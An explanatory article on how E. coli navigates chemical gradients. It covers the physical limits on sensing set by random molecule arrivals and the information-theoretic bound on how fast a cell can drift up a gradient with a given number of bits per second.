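# What Single-Celled Navigation Teaches About the Information Needed to Pursue a Goal

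## How a single cell navigates, and how information is measured

Chemotaxis is movement guided by a chemical gradient, a difference in a substance's concentration from one place to another. Bacteria use it to reach nutrients and escape toxins, white blood cells use it to find infections, and slime mould amoebae use it to gather into multicellular bodies. Biologists understand chemotaxis best in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. *E. coli* has no nervous system and cannot steer. A handful of proteins connect its receptors to its motors. Researchers have identified these proteins and measured much of what they do.

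The bacterium is therefore convenient for measuring how much information about its surroundings an agent needs to pursue a goal, and how much better the agent does with more. Its goal is simple (to get to where the concentration is higher), its progress is visible under a microscope, and information can be measured in bits. In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same kind of measurement to worms, flies and a trained software agent.

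### One cell, step by step

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a roughly straight run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, staying about where it is but ending up pointed in a new direction. The cell moves only by alternating runs and tumbles. According to figures collected in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013), a typical run lasts about one second, at a speed of 20 to 60 micrometres per second, and a typical tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. Runs are not quite straight because water molecules jostle the cell and turn it at random, an effect called rotational diffusion. After ten seconds the cell can be as much as 90 degrees off course, so any information it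 has picked up about its heading is out of date within seconds.

Without a gradient, the cell follows a random walk. In a gradient, the new direction after each tumble is still more or less random, but the timing of the tumbles changes so that runs in good directions last longer.

Suppose a cell is swimming towards more aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it. Aspartate binds to receptors in the cell's membrane, most of which sit in clusters at the ends of the rod-shaped cell. CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that puts phosphate groups on proteins), is attached to these receptors. It normally supplies phosphate to a small messenger protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. Bound aspartate lowers CheA's activity, so less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run continues. Another protein, CheZ, constantly removes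 phosphate from CheY, so the signal is brief. If the cell swims the other way, aspartate comes off the receptors, CheA becomes more active, and a tumble becomes more likely. However, Othmer and colleagues note that the threshold for responding to a falling concentration is high, and that most of the downhill gradients a cell meets in the wild leave its motors at their baseline. The cell therefore climbs the gradient mainly by extending its runs towards higher concentrations.

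With only these parts, the kinase CheA would stay mostly inactive in a cell in a rich broth, and the cell would hardly ever tumble. Adaptation prevents this. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity. Another, CheB, removes them, and it works faster when CheA is active. This feedback returns CheA to its usual activity at any steady background concentration. Othmer and colleagues give the time course after a modest sudden rise in attractant. The probability of counterclockwise rotation stays at its baseline of 0.64 for 0.2 seconds, then climbs to a peak at 0.4 seconds, falls below the baseline after one second, and returns to it after about four.

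Because methylation lags behind, it reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while receptor binding reflects the current concentration. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, describe this lag as the short-term memory the cell uses to compare the two. The pathway therefore signals roughly how fast the concentration is changing. Over a wide range, the signal depends on the relative change, as Micali and Endres (2015) explain in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, so a rise from 100 to 101 has about the same effect as one from 1,000 to 1,010.

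Swimming bacteria seem able to climb a gradient without this kind of memory. Kargeti and colleagues deleted the gene for CheR, then selected the mutants over 30 rounds for their ability to spread through soft agar. The best lines recovered to about half the spreading of the normal strain. They also drifted up gradients in liquid, apparently without any short-term adaptation at the receptors. The mechanism they evolved is less efficient than the original.

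In the theory, the signal is the relative rate at which concentration changes along the cell's path, s = d(log c)/dt. In a gradient that does not change over time, this equals the gradient steepness g (the relative change in concentration per unit distance) multiplied by the cell's velocity up the gradient. At a steepness of 0.1 per millimetre, a cell swimming straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres per second experiences a 0.2% rise in concentration each second. This gradient is shallow, meaning that it barely changes the statistics of the cell's movement, and most of the theory holds only in shallow gradients.

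### Comparing over time, comparing across the body

*E. coli* infers the gradient by comparing concentrations over time as it moves, which is called temporal sensing. Most eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus, such as amoebae and white blood cells) instead use spatial sensing, comparing concentrations across the cell body at a single moment.

In the shallow gradient above, a small swimmer can measure a larger difference in concentration by comparing over time than by comparing across its body. The concentration differs by 0.02% between the ends of a cell two micrometres long, and by ten times as much over one second of swimming. In either case, the cell has to distinguish the difference from the noise caused by molecules arriving at random at its surface. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell derived a physical limit on sensing from this noise in 1977.

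A cell that compares concentrations across its body also has limited time to average out the noise, about as long as it takes to move one body length, according to *Nonlinear dynamics and fluctuations in biological systems* (2018). For *E. coli*, that is around a tenth of a second. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* crawls at 1 to 10 micrometres per minute, so a cell 10 micrometres across has between one and ten minutes. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) says a bacterium has to rely on memory because rotational diffusion scrambles its heading before it can make a reliable comparison across so short a body.

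*Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* (Wheeler, Foster and Durham, 2024) reports spatial sensing in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, though most biologists had long thought bacteria too small for it. This bacterium can drag itself over surfaces with retractable filaments. It does so about ten thousand times more slowly than bacteria swim, and covers less than a fifth of its own length in the minute or so it takes to respond to a gradient. The team first sent a gradient 1.6 metres long flowing past the cells, so that the concentration changed over time much as it does in an ordinary chemotaxis experiment but hardly differed from one end of a cell to the other. The cells reversed direction as often as cells in a constant concentration. The team then exposed stationary cells to a gradient that kept switching direction, and tracked fluorescent proteins that mark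 which end of a cell is the front. These cells did respond, so whether a bacterium can use spatial sensing depends on its speed as much as its size.

Alonso and Kirkegaard (2023), in *Learning optimal integration of spatial and temporal information in noisy chemotaxis*, trained neural networks to steer simulated cells of different sizes. They found that the best strategy shifts smoothly from the temporal method to the spatial one as cell size increases. A mixture of the two did best at radii around two micrometres.

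Mugler and Rose (2026) point out in *Cell sensing* that a cell comparing measurements over time can detect a gradient only by moving along it. Its sensory input therefore depends partly on how it moves.

### Drift speed and chemotactic index

Researchers usually measure a bacterium's performance by its drift speed, which is its average speed up the gradient. They often divide this by its swimming speed. A cell that swims at 20 micrometres per second and drifts at 1 has a relative drift of 5%, so nearly all its swimming cancels out.

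The chemotactic index is the more common measure for cells that sense across their bodies. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) defines it as the average cosine of the angle between the direction of movement and the gradient. Licata (2026), in *The Chemotactic Index for Spatial Gradient Sensing*, defines it as net displacement towards the source divided by path length. The two are equal for a cell moving at constant speed in a straight gradient, since each stretch of path contributes its length times the cosine of its angle to the net displacement. The index is 0 for random movement and 1 for a straight line to the source. A bacterium's relative drift is nearly the same quantity, so the two measures can share a scale, although a run-and-tumble swimmer in a shallow gradient could not reach a score that would be good for a crawling amoeba.

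### What a bit is, and what a hundredth of one is worth

Claude Shannon introduced information theory in 1948 to describe messages sent through noisy channels. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes of X have probabilities p, the entropy H(X) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

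I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it is symmetric: Y tells as much about X as X tells about Y. To say that a cell "learns" something, in this literature, means no more than that some quantity inside it carries mutual information about the world outside.

Suppose a cell is equally likely to be heading up or down the gradient, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its direction. A very poor sensor gives a yes-or-no reading that is right 55% of the time. After a reading, the odds are 55 to 45, which leaves 0.9928 bits of uncertainty, so the reading provided 0.0072 bits of information.

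Imagine a walker on a line who takes one step for every reading, in the direction the reading favours. If each reading has a 55% chance of being right, the walker gains a tenth of a step per reading on average (0.55 minus 0.45). After 100 readings it is 10 steps ahead on average, give or take 10, and about one walker in eight is behind where it started. After 1,000 readings the average is 100 steps, give or take 31, and fewer than one walker in a thousand is behind. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number, so many weak readings add up to reliable progress even though the walker never knows which way is up.

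The example assumes that each error is independent of the ones before it. If one wrong reading tended to be followed by a hundred more, the walker would spend long stretches moving the wrong way, and the scatter would shrink much more slowly relative to the gain. Real biochemical noise does persist for a while, which is one reason we can't measure a cell's information just by counting its readings.

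The walker's speed grows more slowly than the information its sensor provides. A perfect sensor would deliver a full bit per reading, about 138 times as much as the poor sensor, but would make the walker only ten times as fast. For weak sensors, information grows roughly as the square of the bias, so a sensor that is right 52.5% of the time has half the bias of the poor sensor and provides a quarter of the information, 0.0018 bits. The first small amounts of information therefore add the most speed per bit, at least in a task like this one, where mistakes do little harm and can be undone.

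A swimming bacterium receives input continuously, not in separate readings, and can tumble at any moment. The relevant quantity is therefore an information rate, in bits per second, between the full time courses of two changing signals. For comparison, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) note in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* that a cell would need one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to determine with certainty before each decision to tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. The walker example suggests that a cell might need far less.

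What follows relies mainly on two results from information theory. The first is the data processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Suppose the 55% reading passes through a relay that copies it correctly nine times out of ten. The output is right 54% of the time and carries 0.0046 bits, so more than a third of the information is lost, and no later step can recover it. (Pooling several readings does help, but that means using more data.) In the bacterium, the signal passes from molecules at the surface to the kinase CheA, then to CheY, then to the motors. The motors cannot receive more information about the signal than CheA's activity carries, which is why an experimenter can measure that activity and still say something about behaviour.

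The other is rate-distortion theory, which starts with how good an outcome has to be and finds the least information that could produce it. "Distortion" is the penalty used to measure how bad an outcome is. For guessing a fair coin toss, reversing the calculation above shows that being right 55% of the time takes at least 0.0072 bits, 90% takes 0.53, and 99% takes 0.92. Mattingly and colleagues used drift speed instead of correct guesses to measure the outcome. This choice matters because a cell can drift up the gradient without being able to detect which way it is heading at any given moment. It is not obvious which penalty applies to a real cell's behaviour. *Inferring the Chemotaxis Distortion Function from Cellular Decision Strategies* (2025) tries to work it out from the decisions that cells make.

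### When the cell makes its own signal

The mutual information rate between the signal and the cell's behaviour does not measure what the cell knows. Mattingly and colleagues explain that in a static gradient the signal comes entirely from the cell's own motion. Consider a mutant that runs and tumbles at fixed rates, whatever binds to its receptors. The concentration around it rises or falls while it runs and stays about the same while it tumbles, so someone with only the record of concentrations could tell fairly well when it was tumbling. The mutual information is therefore positive, although the environment has not affected the cell's behaviour and the cell makes no net progress up the gradient.

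What is needed is a measure with a direction. Transfer entropy is the amount by which the past of one signal improves the prediction of another, beyond what that other signal's own past already provides. Written for the signal s and the action a, per unit time:

T(s→a) = H(next a | past a) − H(next a | past a, past s)

For the mutant, T(s→a) is zero because knowing the concentrations doesn't help predict its next tumble. The reverse quantity, T(a→s), is not zero. If the two signals never jump at the same instant, the mutual information rate is exactly the sum of T(s→a) and T(a→s). T(s→a) is the sensing-to-action flow, which papers also call reactive or feedforward, and T(a→s) is the action-to-sensing flow, also called active or feedback.

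A small model by Chen and colleagues provides a numerical example of this. The modeled cell either runs or tumbles, and it faces either up or down. Suppose it changes direction ten times as often while tumbling as while running, its runs and tumbles last equally long on average, and it tumbles at the same rate whichever way it faces. Their formulas then give a sensing-to-action flow of exactly zero and an action-to-sensing flow of about 0.31 bits in the time of an average tumble. A researcher who did not separate the two flows would mistake the 0.31 bits for information the cell had sensed, although it senses nothing.

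Estimating the whole past from data is hard, so Chen and colleagues use only the present state of each signal, which is practical for recorded tracks and gives an upper bound on the full quantity. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, use the full histories because a cell's response depends on how the concentration has been changing as well as its present value. They find the one-step version insufficient for the relation they derive between information and performance. Bit rates from the two methods are not directly comparable.

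Even the sensing-to-action flow can overstate how much useful information a cell has, because it counts everything the cell's internal state carries about past signals, and some of that is out of date. In the model of Mattingly and colleagues, the best possible response depends only on the current rate of change of concentration. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) therefore separates information about the current signal, which is what matters for behaviour, from information about all past signals. A kinase whose activity reflected which way the cell was swimming ten seconds and several tumbles ago would carry a lot of information about past signals but be of little help in deciding whether to tumble now.

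Two efficiencies describe how much a navigating cell learns, compared with what it could, and how well it uses what it learns. Sensing efficiency is the information in the cell's internal signal divided by the information available at the physical sensing limit, the most that any cell could extract from the random arrival of molecules at its surface. Use efficiency is the cell's actual drift speed divided by the highest drift speed possible with the information it acquires. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers have used the same Greek letter, η, for both, but a cell could do well on one and badly on the other.

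## Theory of the physical limit on sensing

A cell can learn about a chemical only from the molecules that reach it, and molecules arrive at random. A cluster of receptors might catch 1,000 in one interval and 1,040 in the next, even though the concentration has not changed. In *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977), Berg and Purcell calculated how accurately any cell could measure concentration despite this randomness, and later theories of the limit build on their calculation.

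### Estimating a concentration

Berg and Purcell began with an imaginary device that instantly counts every molecule inside a sphere of radius a. If the average count is N, chance alone makes the counts vary by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. A sphere one micrometre in radius holds about 2,500 molecules at a concentration of one micromolar, so a single count is typically off by 2%.

Averaging several counts reduces the error, but only if diffusion has had time to bring in different molecules between them. This takes about a²/D, where D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast the molecules spread. In a time T the device can therefore make about DT/a² useful counts, each of roughly ca³ molecules at concentration c. Multiplying the two gives about DacT molecules in total, so

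δc/c ≈ 1/√(DacT)

The radius appears only to the first power because a larger sphere holds more molecules but takes longer to exchange them. The exact calculation for this device multiplies DacT by 5π/3. For a small molecule in water (D of about 1,000 square micrometres per second) at one micromolar, measuring the concentration with a 1% error takes about three milliseconds.

A real cell has receptors instead of a counting device. Berg and Purcell found that its error depends only on how many new molecules the receptors catch. A molecule that leaves a receptor and later returns adds no information, because its return depends on where it was released and not on the concentration further away. One receptor with a binding site a nanometre in radius would need about 17 seconds to reach an error of 1%. A few thousand receptors scattered over the cell do nearly as well as the ideal device. About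 3,100 receptors cover less than a thousandth of the cell's surface but catch half as many molecules as a completely absorbing surface would. They catch this many because a molecule that hits the surface usually hits it many more times before it diffuses away.

The cell can't get around this limit by moving. It drags a layer of nearly still water with it, and molecules still have to diffuse across that layer. Swimming at 30 micrometres per second increases the rate at which molecules reach the cell by only 2.5%, and doubling that rate would require swimming at about 3 millimetres per second. Stirring the water enough to double the rate would take more than ten thousand times the power needed to propel the cell.

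### Estimating a change

A bacterium climbing a gradient needs to know how fast the concentration is changing, which is harder to measure than the concentration itself. Mora and Wingreen (2010), in *Limits of sensing temporal concentration changes by single cells*, derived the limit for this task. They considered a concentration that rises steadily during a time window of length T, and a spherical cell that absorbs every molecule that touches it. If r molecules arrive per second on average, the best possible estimate of s, the relative rate of change, has a variance (squared error) of

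12/(rT³)

The cube comes from the timing of the arrivals. When the concentration is rising, more molecules arrive late in the window than early. An arrival at time t from the midpoint contributes information about the slope in proportion to t², so arrivals near the ends contribute the most. Summing rt² over the window gives rT³/12, and the variance of the best estimate of the slope is the reciprocal of this sum, 12/(rT³).

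Suppose 120,000 molecules arrive per second, roughly the rate at *E. coli*'s receptors in one micromolar aspartate. After one second of counting, the error in s is 1% per second. The cell in the earlier example, swimming straight up a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre, experiences a rise of 0.2% per second. In a gradient half as steep, the rise is 0.1% per second, a tenth of the error. The error falls to 0.35% per second after two seconds of counting and to 0.1% after about 4.6 seconds, by which time the cell has usually tumbled several times.

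How the cell processes the arrivals also matters, though less. A receptor alternates between empty and occupied, and only the length of the empty periods depends on the concentration. The simplest method, tracking the fraction of time the receptor is occupied, also includes the random variation in the occupied periods. Mora and Wingreen found that this doubles the variance compared with the best statistical method, which ignores those periods. *E. coli*'s receptors signal for as long as a molecule stays bound, so they do not use the better method. A receptor that did would have to spend energy or keep a store of signalling proteins ready to release.

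### The argument that bacteria are close to the limit

Berg and Purcell did not have this formula, but they asked a similar question about real bacteria. They supposed that a cell compares the occupancy of its receptors over two successive intervals, each of length T, and required the difference to be larger than its standard error. For a cell whose receptors catch half of what a completely absorbing surface would, this gives

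T³ > 2/(πDac(1 − p)s²)

where p is the fraction of receptors occupied. The whole comparison takes 2T. Berg and Purcell argued that it had to fit within a single run, because what a cell learns about one heading is of little use after a tumble has given it another.

Berg and Purcell then applied the condition to published experiments. In one, bacteria doubled their average run length, from 0.67 to 1.34 seconds, when the concentration of the amino acid glutamate rose steadily. An ideal cell would have needed at least 0.09 seconds to detect that rise. The minimum was 0.27 seconds for an experiment with serine, and 0.6 and 1.4 seconds for the weakest responses to two other attractants. They concluded that the bacteria were making comparisons in about one second. Since much longer comparisons would have been useless, they judged the system's design "nearly optimum". Almost forty years later, *Sense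 and sensitivity* (2015), a review, still held this view, calling it remarkable that *E. coli*'s sensing machinery works very near the physical limit.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they look. The condition depends on the cube of the time, so a cell with modestly more time than it needs gets far more information than it needs. In the glutamate experiment, a cell with 0.67 seconds available could have used only one in 450 of the molecules it caught and still met the condition. Only the last two experiments gave times close to the length of a run, and Berg and Purcell called those difficult to analyse, partly because the gradient was hard to define.

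Berg and Purcell's conclusion also implied that the receptors would be scattered widely over the cell's surface and that nearly every captured molecule would affect the motors. But the receptors sit in dense clusters. By their calculation, packing 3,100 scattered receptors into one patch would reduce the number of molecules captured almost thirtyfold. That arrangement would be strange if a shortage of molecules limited the cell's sensing.

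The more basic problem is requiring a cell to judge the gradient correctly within one run. Henry Mattingly and colleagues reject this requirement in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, published in final form as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026). A tumble makes the cell's information about its heading out of date, but the cell keeps the distance it has already gained. A cell whose decisions are only slightly better than chance therefore gains a little ground per run on average, like the walker with the 55% sensor, and these gains accumulate over many runs.

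If this is right, a low signal-to-noise ratio slows a cell's climb, but the cell needs no minimum ratio to make progress on average. Berg and Purcell's condition requires a ratio above 16/3, or about 5.3, in the notation of Mattingly and colleagues, who simulated cells at a ratio of 0.15, about 35 times lower. Simulated cells that made ideal use of every arriving molecule climbed the gradient, and so did those with the internal noise measured in *E. coli*.

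### The limit as an information rate

Because no set level of accuracy counts as success, the useful quantity is the rate at which a cell can gain information, measured in bits per second. Deriving this rate requires descriptions of the signal and the noise.

In a static, shallow gradient, the signal s is the steepness g times the cell's velocity v up the gradient, and v varies almost as it would with no gradient. The velocity v has variance σ², and its correlation with earlier values fades exponentially over a time τ, which depends on how often the cell tumbles, how much each tumble changes its heading, and rotational diffusion. Molecules arrive at an average rate r, which rises and falls slightly with the concentration, and the number arriving per second varies randomly with variance r.

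An ideal cell would estimate the current signal from all past arrivals, giving each moment the weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible. Arrivals u seconds ago are useful because the concentration then depended on how the cell had been swimming, and the cell is probably still swimming in a similar direction. Their covariance with the current signal is

C(u) = r g²σ²τ e^(−u/τ)

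When the signal is weak, the share of its variance that the best estimate captures, ρ², is the sum of C(u)²/r over all past times, divided by the variance of the signal, g²σ²:

ρ² ≈ r g²σ²τ³/2 = γ/4, where γ = 2 r g²σ²τ³

Here γ is the signal-to-noise ratio from the argument about single runs. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* reaches the same result with a Wiener filter, a standard method for finding the best estimate of a changing signal from past data. It also gives the formula for stronger signals.

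For quantities with bell-shaped distributions, the mutual information between the estimate and the signal is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. When ρ² is small, this is about ρ²/2, or γ/8. This is the amount of information an ideal cell has about the current signal at any moment.

The stock goes out of date as the cell changes direction. If no more molecules arrived, the information in the old ones about the signal at a later time would fall exponentially, at a rate of 2/τ per second. In steady swimming the stock stays level, so new arrivals must replace information exactly as fast as it expires. The information rate is therefore

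(2/τ) × (γ/8) = γ/(4τ) nats per second

This is why Mattingly and colleagues describe the rate as predictive information. They define it as the transfer entropy from the current signal to the arrivals, and prove that it equals the rate at which past arrivals become less predictive of the signal as one looks further ahead. If the signal never changed, the cell would need no new information once it had identified the signal.

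The data processing inequality implies that no later step in the pathway can carry more of this information than the molecule arrivals do. The proof assumes a gradient shallow enough that the cell's responses barely change the signals it later receives. It also leaves out comparisons across the cell's body. Berg and Purcell had given one reason to discount such comparisons in a swimming bacterium. Its motion makes more molecules hit the front than the back, and in the serine experiment this difference would have looked like a gradient 600 times steeper than the real one.

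### The numbers for one gradient

Mattingly and colleagues measured how *E. coli* swims in one micromolar aspartate. The variance of velocity along the gradient was 146 square micrometres per second squared, and the correlation time was 1.19 seconds. They put the arrival rate at about 120,000 molecules per second. In a gradient of 0.05 per millimetre, or 0.00005 per micrometre,

γ = 2 × 120,000 × (0.00005)² × 146 × 1.19³ ≈ 0.15

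The limit is then 0.15/(4 × 1.19), or about 0.031 nats per second, which is 0.045 bits per second.

Even this figure is too high, because the short formula holds only for very weak signals. It leaves out the concentration changes from the cell's earlier swimming, which the estimate has to separate from the most recent change. The error depends on the square root of γ, here 0.39, so it is large even when γ looks small. The full formula gives about 0.025 bits per second. In a gradient five times shallower, the short formula's result is only about 16% too high.

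At γ = 0.15, a cell that made perfect use of every molecule reaching its receptors would capture about 2% of the variance in its signal. It would acquire a few hundredths of a bit per run, while certainty would require one bit. Real *E. coli* cells acquire far less than this ideal cell would.

This calculation uses the rate at which molecules arrive at a disc 60 nanometres in radius, about the size of *E. coli*'s receptor cluster. A cell one micrometre in radius that absorbed molecules over its whole surface would catch about 50 times as many. The limit therefore applies to a cell with *E. coli*'s cluster and swimming pattern, and a differently built cell could have a higher limit. The calculation also assumes that the receptors absorb each molecule they detect. If returning molecules could be counted as new ones, the limit would be somewhat lower.

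### Why the cube matters

Doubling the correlation time raises the signal-to-noise ratio, γ, eightfold. A cell that keeps its direction for twice as long travels twice as far up or down the gradient, so the change in concentration doubles and its square quadruples. The cell also has twice as long to count molecules, which halves the variance of the noise. The information rate rises only fourfold, because each piece of information stays useful for twice as long. Doubling the swimming speed also quadruples the information rate, while doubling the concentration only doubles it.

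Any estimate of the limit therefore depends strongly on how long the ideal cell averages. In 2019 Brumley and colleagues argued that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* senses chemicals with an accuracy within a factor of about six of the physical limit. In their model, cells estimate the signal afresh every 0.1 seconds. According to Mattingly and colleagues, the signal stays correlated for about 0.45 seconds, so an ideal cell could average for longer. Replacing 0.1 with 0.45 raises the limit by a factor of 4.5 cubed, or about 90, and puts the bacterium that much further below it.

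In the same theory, the ideal filter for averaging arrivals reacts to a sudden rise and then returns fully to its resting level, as *E. coli*'s pathway does. With weak signals, it averages recent arrivals over about as long as the cell keeps its direction, because older arrivals are only weakly related to its present heading. It compares this average with a baseline taken over a longer period, which lengthens as the signal gets weaker. At γ = 0.15, the two periods are about 1.3 and 2.8 seconds.

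### Relevant and total information

The rate γ/(4τ) includes only behaviourally relevant information. The total rate is the information that the next moment of kinase activity adds about the signal's entire history.

*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* estimates that about 88% of the information in *E. coli*'s kinase activity is relevant to the current signal in one micromolar aspartate, and that the share is higher in much weaker or stronger backgrounds. The estimate relies on biochemical studies in which the kinase responds within about a sixtieth of a second, much faster than the signal changes. Although the activity takes several seconds to adapt, little of its information is out of date, because later steps in the pathway can use the whole record of the activity, and new changes in that record mostly reflect the current signal.

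In 2023, Tjalma and colleagues found a relevant share of about 1% in a model of the same pathway. Their figure is far below 88% because it covers only the level of a messenger molecule at one instant, whereas the 88% figure allows for the full record. A single reading is a poor guide to a rate of change, just as a car's position is a poor guide to its speed.

In the formula behind the 88% estimate, the relevant share of information falls as the cell's internal noise falls, so a better sensor carries proportionally more information about the past. Molecule arrivals depend on the concentration, which at any moment is the sum of all the rises and falls the cell has swum through. Measuring sensing efficiency with total information would therefore compare the cell with a limit made up largely of information that doesn't help it decide when to tumble.

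## Theory of the speed limit set by information

An information rate measures how much a cell learns each second, but not how fast the cell can climb a gradient with that information. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly and colleagues derived the highest drift speed that a cell swimming like *E. coli* could reach with a given number of bits per second. They calculated the drift that a response to the gradient produces and the information it uses, then found the response that produces the most drift for a given amount of information.

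### The model

In the model, a running cell swims at a constant speed v₀ while rotational diffusion turns it at a rate set by the coefficient D_r. A tumbling cell stays in place and takes a new heading, which may resemble the old one. The persistence α is the average cosine of the angle between the two headings, so it is 0 if tumbles are random. Without a gradient, a running cell starts to tumble at a rate λ, a tumbling cell starts to run at another fixed rate, and the cell spends a fraction P of its time running. For a typical cell, Mattingly and colleagues measured a v₀ of 22.6 micrometres per second, D_r of 0.044 radians squared per second, α of 0.06, λ of 0.89 per second and P of 0.89.

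A gradient changes only the tumble rate, from λ to λ(1 − ε). When ε is 0.2, the cell is 20% less likely than usual to tumble at that moment. The value of ε averages zero, but it can depend in any way on all the signals the cell has received. The model contains no receptors or proteins, so the result holds for any internal mechanism that works by changing when the cell tumbles.

The model also treats the chance of tumbling as independent of how long the cell has been running. Real motors have slow internal fluctuations that sometimes produce unusually long runs. Mattingly and colleagues cite predictions that these fluctuations raise drift by at most 10% in shallow gradients.

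### Drift gained and information used

Let θ be the angle between the cell's heading and the gradient, so that cos θ is 1 for a cell swimming straight up and −1 for one swimming straight down. The drift speed is v₀P times the average of cos θ among running cells. Rotational diffusion pulls this average towards zero at a rate 2D_r, and tumbles do so at a rate (1 − α)λ. The response counteracts them by making the cell keep good headings longer than bad ones, which adds (1 − α)λ⟨ε cos θ⟩ per second, where the angle brackets mean an average over running cells. In steady swimming the gain and the losses balance, so

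v_d/v₀ = qP⟨ε cos θ⟩, where q = (1 − α)λ / [(1 − α)λ + 2D_r]

Here v_d is the drift speed and q is the share of the cell's turning that comes from tumbles, about 0.90 for the typical cell. Locsei (2007), in *Persistence of direction increases the drift velocity of run and tumble chemotaxis*, derived the drift speed for cells with both persistence and rotational diffusion. Mattingly and colleagues rewrote the result in this form.

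The information used is the sensing-to-action flow, here from the signal to the cell's runs and tumbles. In a short time dt, a running cell tumbles with probability λ(1 − ε)dt, whereas its past runs and tumbles alone would predict a probability very close to λdt. For small ε, the resulting information rate is

I = λP⟨ε²⟩ / (2 ln 2) bits per second

The ends of tumbles add nothing, because the signal does not affect them.

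A cell can use information without climbing the gradient, because the information depends on the average of ε², which is positive for any response, while the drift depends on the average of ε cos θ, which can be positive, negative or zero. A cell that tumbled less whenever the concentration was changing fast, in either direction, would use information and make no progress. One with the right response but the wrong sign would descend the gradient, using as much information as a cell that climbed it. A cell that responded one second late would use about as much information as one that responded immediately, but would drift only 40% as fast, because its heading would often have changed by then. In *Information processing constrains how E. coli bacteria navigate chemical gradients*, Fadelli (2022) reports Mattingly and colleagues' point that a strategy that uses a lot of information does not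 necessarily make a cell climb quickly.

### The best response and the bound

Rate-distortion theory, with drift speed as the measure of the outcome, turns this into an optimisation problem: hold I fixed and find the ε that gives the most drift. Mattingly and colleagues solved it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising one quantity while holding another constant. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leads to the same answer more directly. The average of a product can't exceed the square root of the product of the two mean squares, so

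⟨ε cos θ⟩ ≤ √(⟨ε²⟩⟨cos²θ⟩)

The two sides are equal only when ε is proportional to cos θ. In a static gradient, cos θ is proportional to the current signal. The best response therefore changes the tumble rate in proportion to the current signal, regardless of past signals.

In a shallow gradient the cell's headings remain almost evenly spread over all directions, so ⟨cos²θ⟩ is 1/3. Substituting this and the formula for I into the formula for drift gives the bound:

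v_d/v₀ ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / (12 D_r)), where F = q√(8 D_r P/λ)

No real cell can respond optimally, because it has to compare concentrations over some period to find out how fast they are changing. But Mattingly and colleagues show that for any response in a shallow gradient, the bound becomes an equality if I includes only information about the current signal. In the cell with the one-second delay, about 16% of the information is about the current signal, so the cell drifts at 40% of the maximum speed (the square root of 0.16 is 0.4). The delay would matter less for some other signals, such as a regular oscillation, where a past value could predict the present one very well.

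### What the terms mean

The factor ln 2 converts bits to nats. Rotational diffusion makes a running cell lose its heading in about 1/(2D_r) seconds, or 11 seconds for *E. coli*. The quantity under the square root is one sixth of the information, in nats, that the cell acquires in this time. A more viscous liquid would turn the cell more slowly, so the cell could go further on the same number of bits per second if F and its run speed stayed the same.

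F lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles suits its surroundings. Mattingly and colleagues calculated a value of 0.531 for the typical cell. A value of 1 would require tumbles that take no time, completely randomize the cell's direction, and occur at a rate of 2D_r, so that tumbling and rotational diffusion turned the cell equally fast. That rate is about one tumble every 11 seconds, but the typical cell runs for only about 1.1 seconds before tumbling. If the typical cell tumbled at the best rate and its other parameters stayed the same, F would rise to about 0.91.

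A cell that tumbles too often divides the available information among too many runs, while one that tumbles too rarely has its direction set mostly by rotational diffusion, which doesn't depend on what the cell has sensed. Simulations in *The role of tumbling frequency and persistence in optimal run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (2017) also gave the fastest drift when tumbling and rotational diffusion occurred at similar rates. Mattingly and colleagues point out that more frequent tumbling may still be better for *E. coli* in places like semisolid agar, where a cell has to turn to escape traps.

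Persistence lowers F, yet Locsei found that it can markedly increase drift. The two results are compatible because Locsei kept the cell's response fixed, while the bound keeps the cell's information fixed. A cell that turns less in each tumble keeps its direction for longer, so what it sensed a second ago is more informative about its present heading. This gain in relevant information can more than make up for the lower F. The 2017 simulations produced the same improvement without persistence, by lowering the tumble rate.

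### A hundredth of a bit per second

Suppose a typical cell acquires 0.01 bits per second. In 11 seconds it acquires 0.11 bits, or 0.079 nats. Dividing by six gives 0.013, whose square root is 0.114, and multiplying by F gives 0.061. The cell can therefore drift at up to 6% of its run speed, or about 1.4 micrometres per second. To reach that speed, it would have to tumble 23% less often than usual when heading straight up the gradient and 23% more often when heading straight down. Its runs would average about 1.5 seconds at the upward rate and 0.9 seconds at the downward rate.

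The typical cell makes about 0.8 runs per second, so it gets 0.013 bits per run, about an eightieth of the one bit it would need to be certain of its direction. A yes-or-no sensor that provided 0.013 bits per reading would be right only about 57% of the time. Like the walker with the 55% sensor, the cell can still make steady progress.

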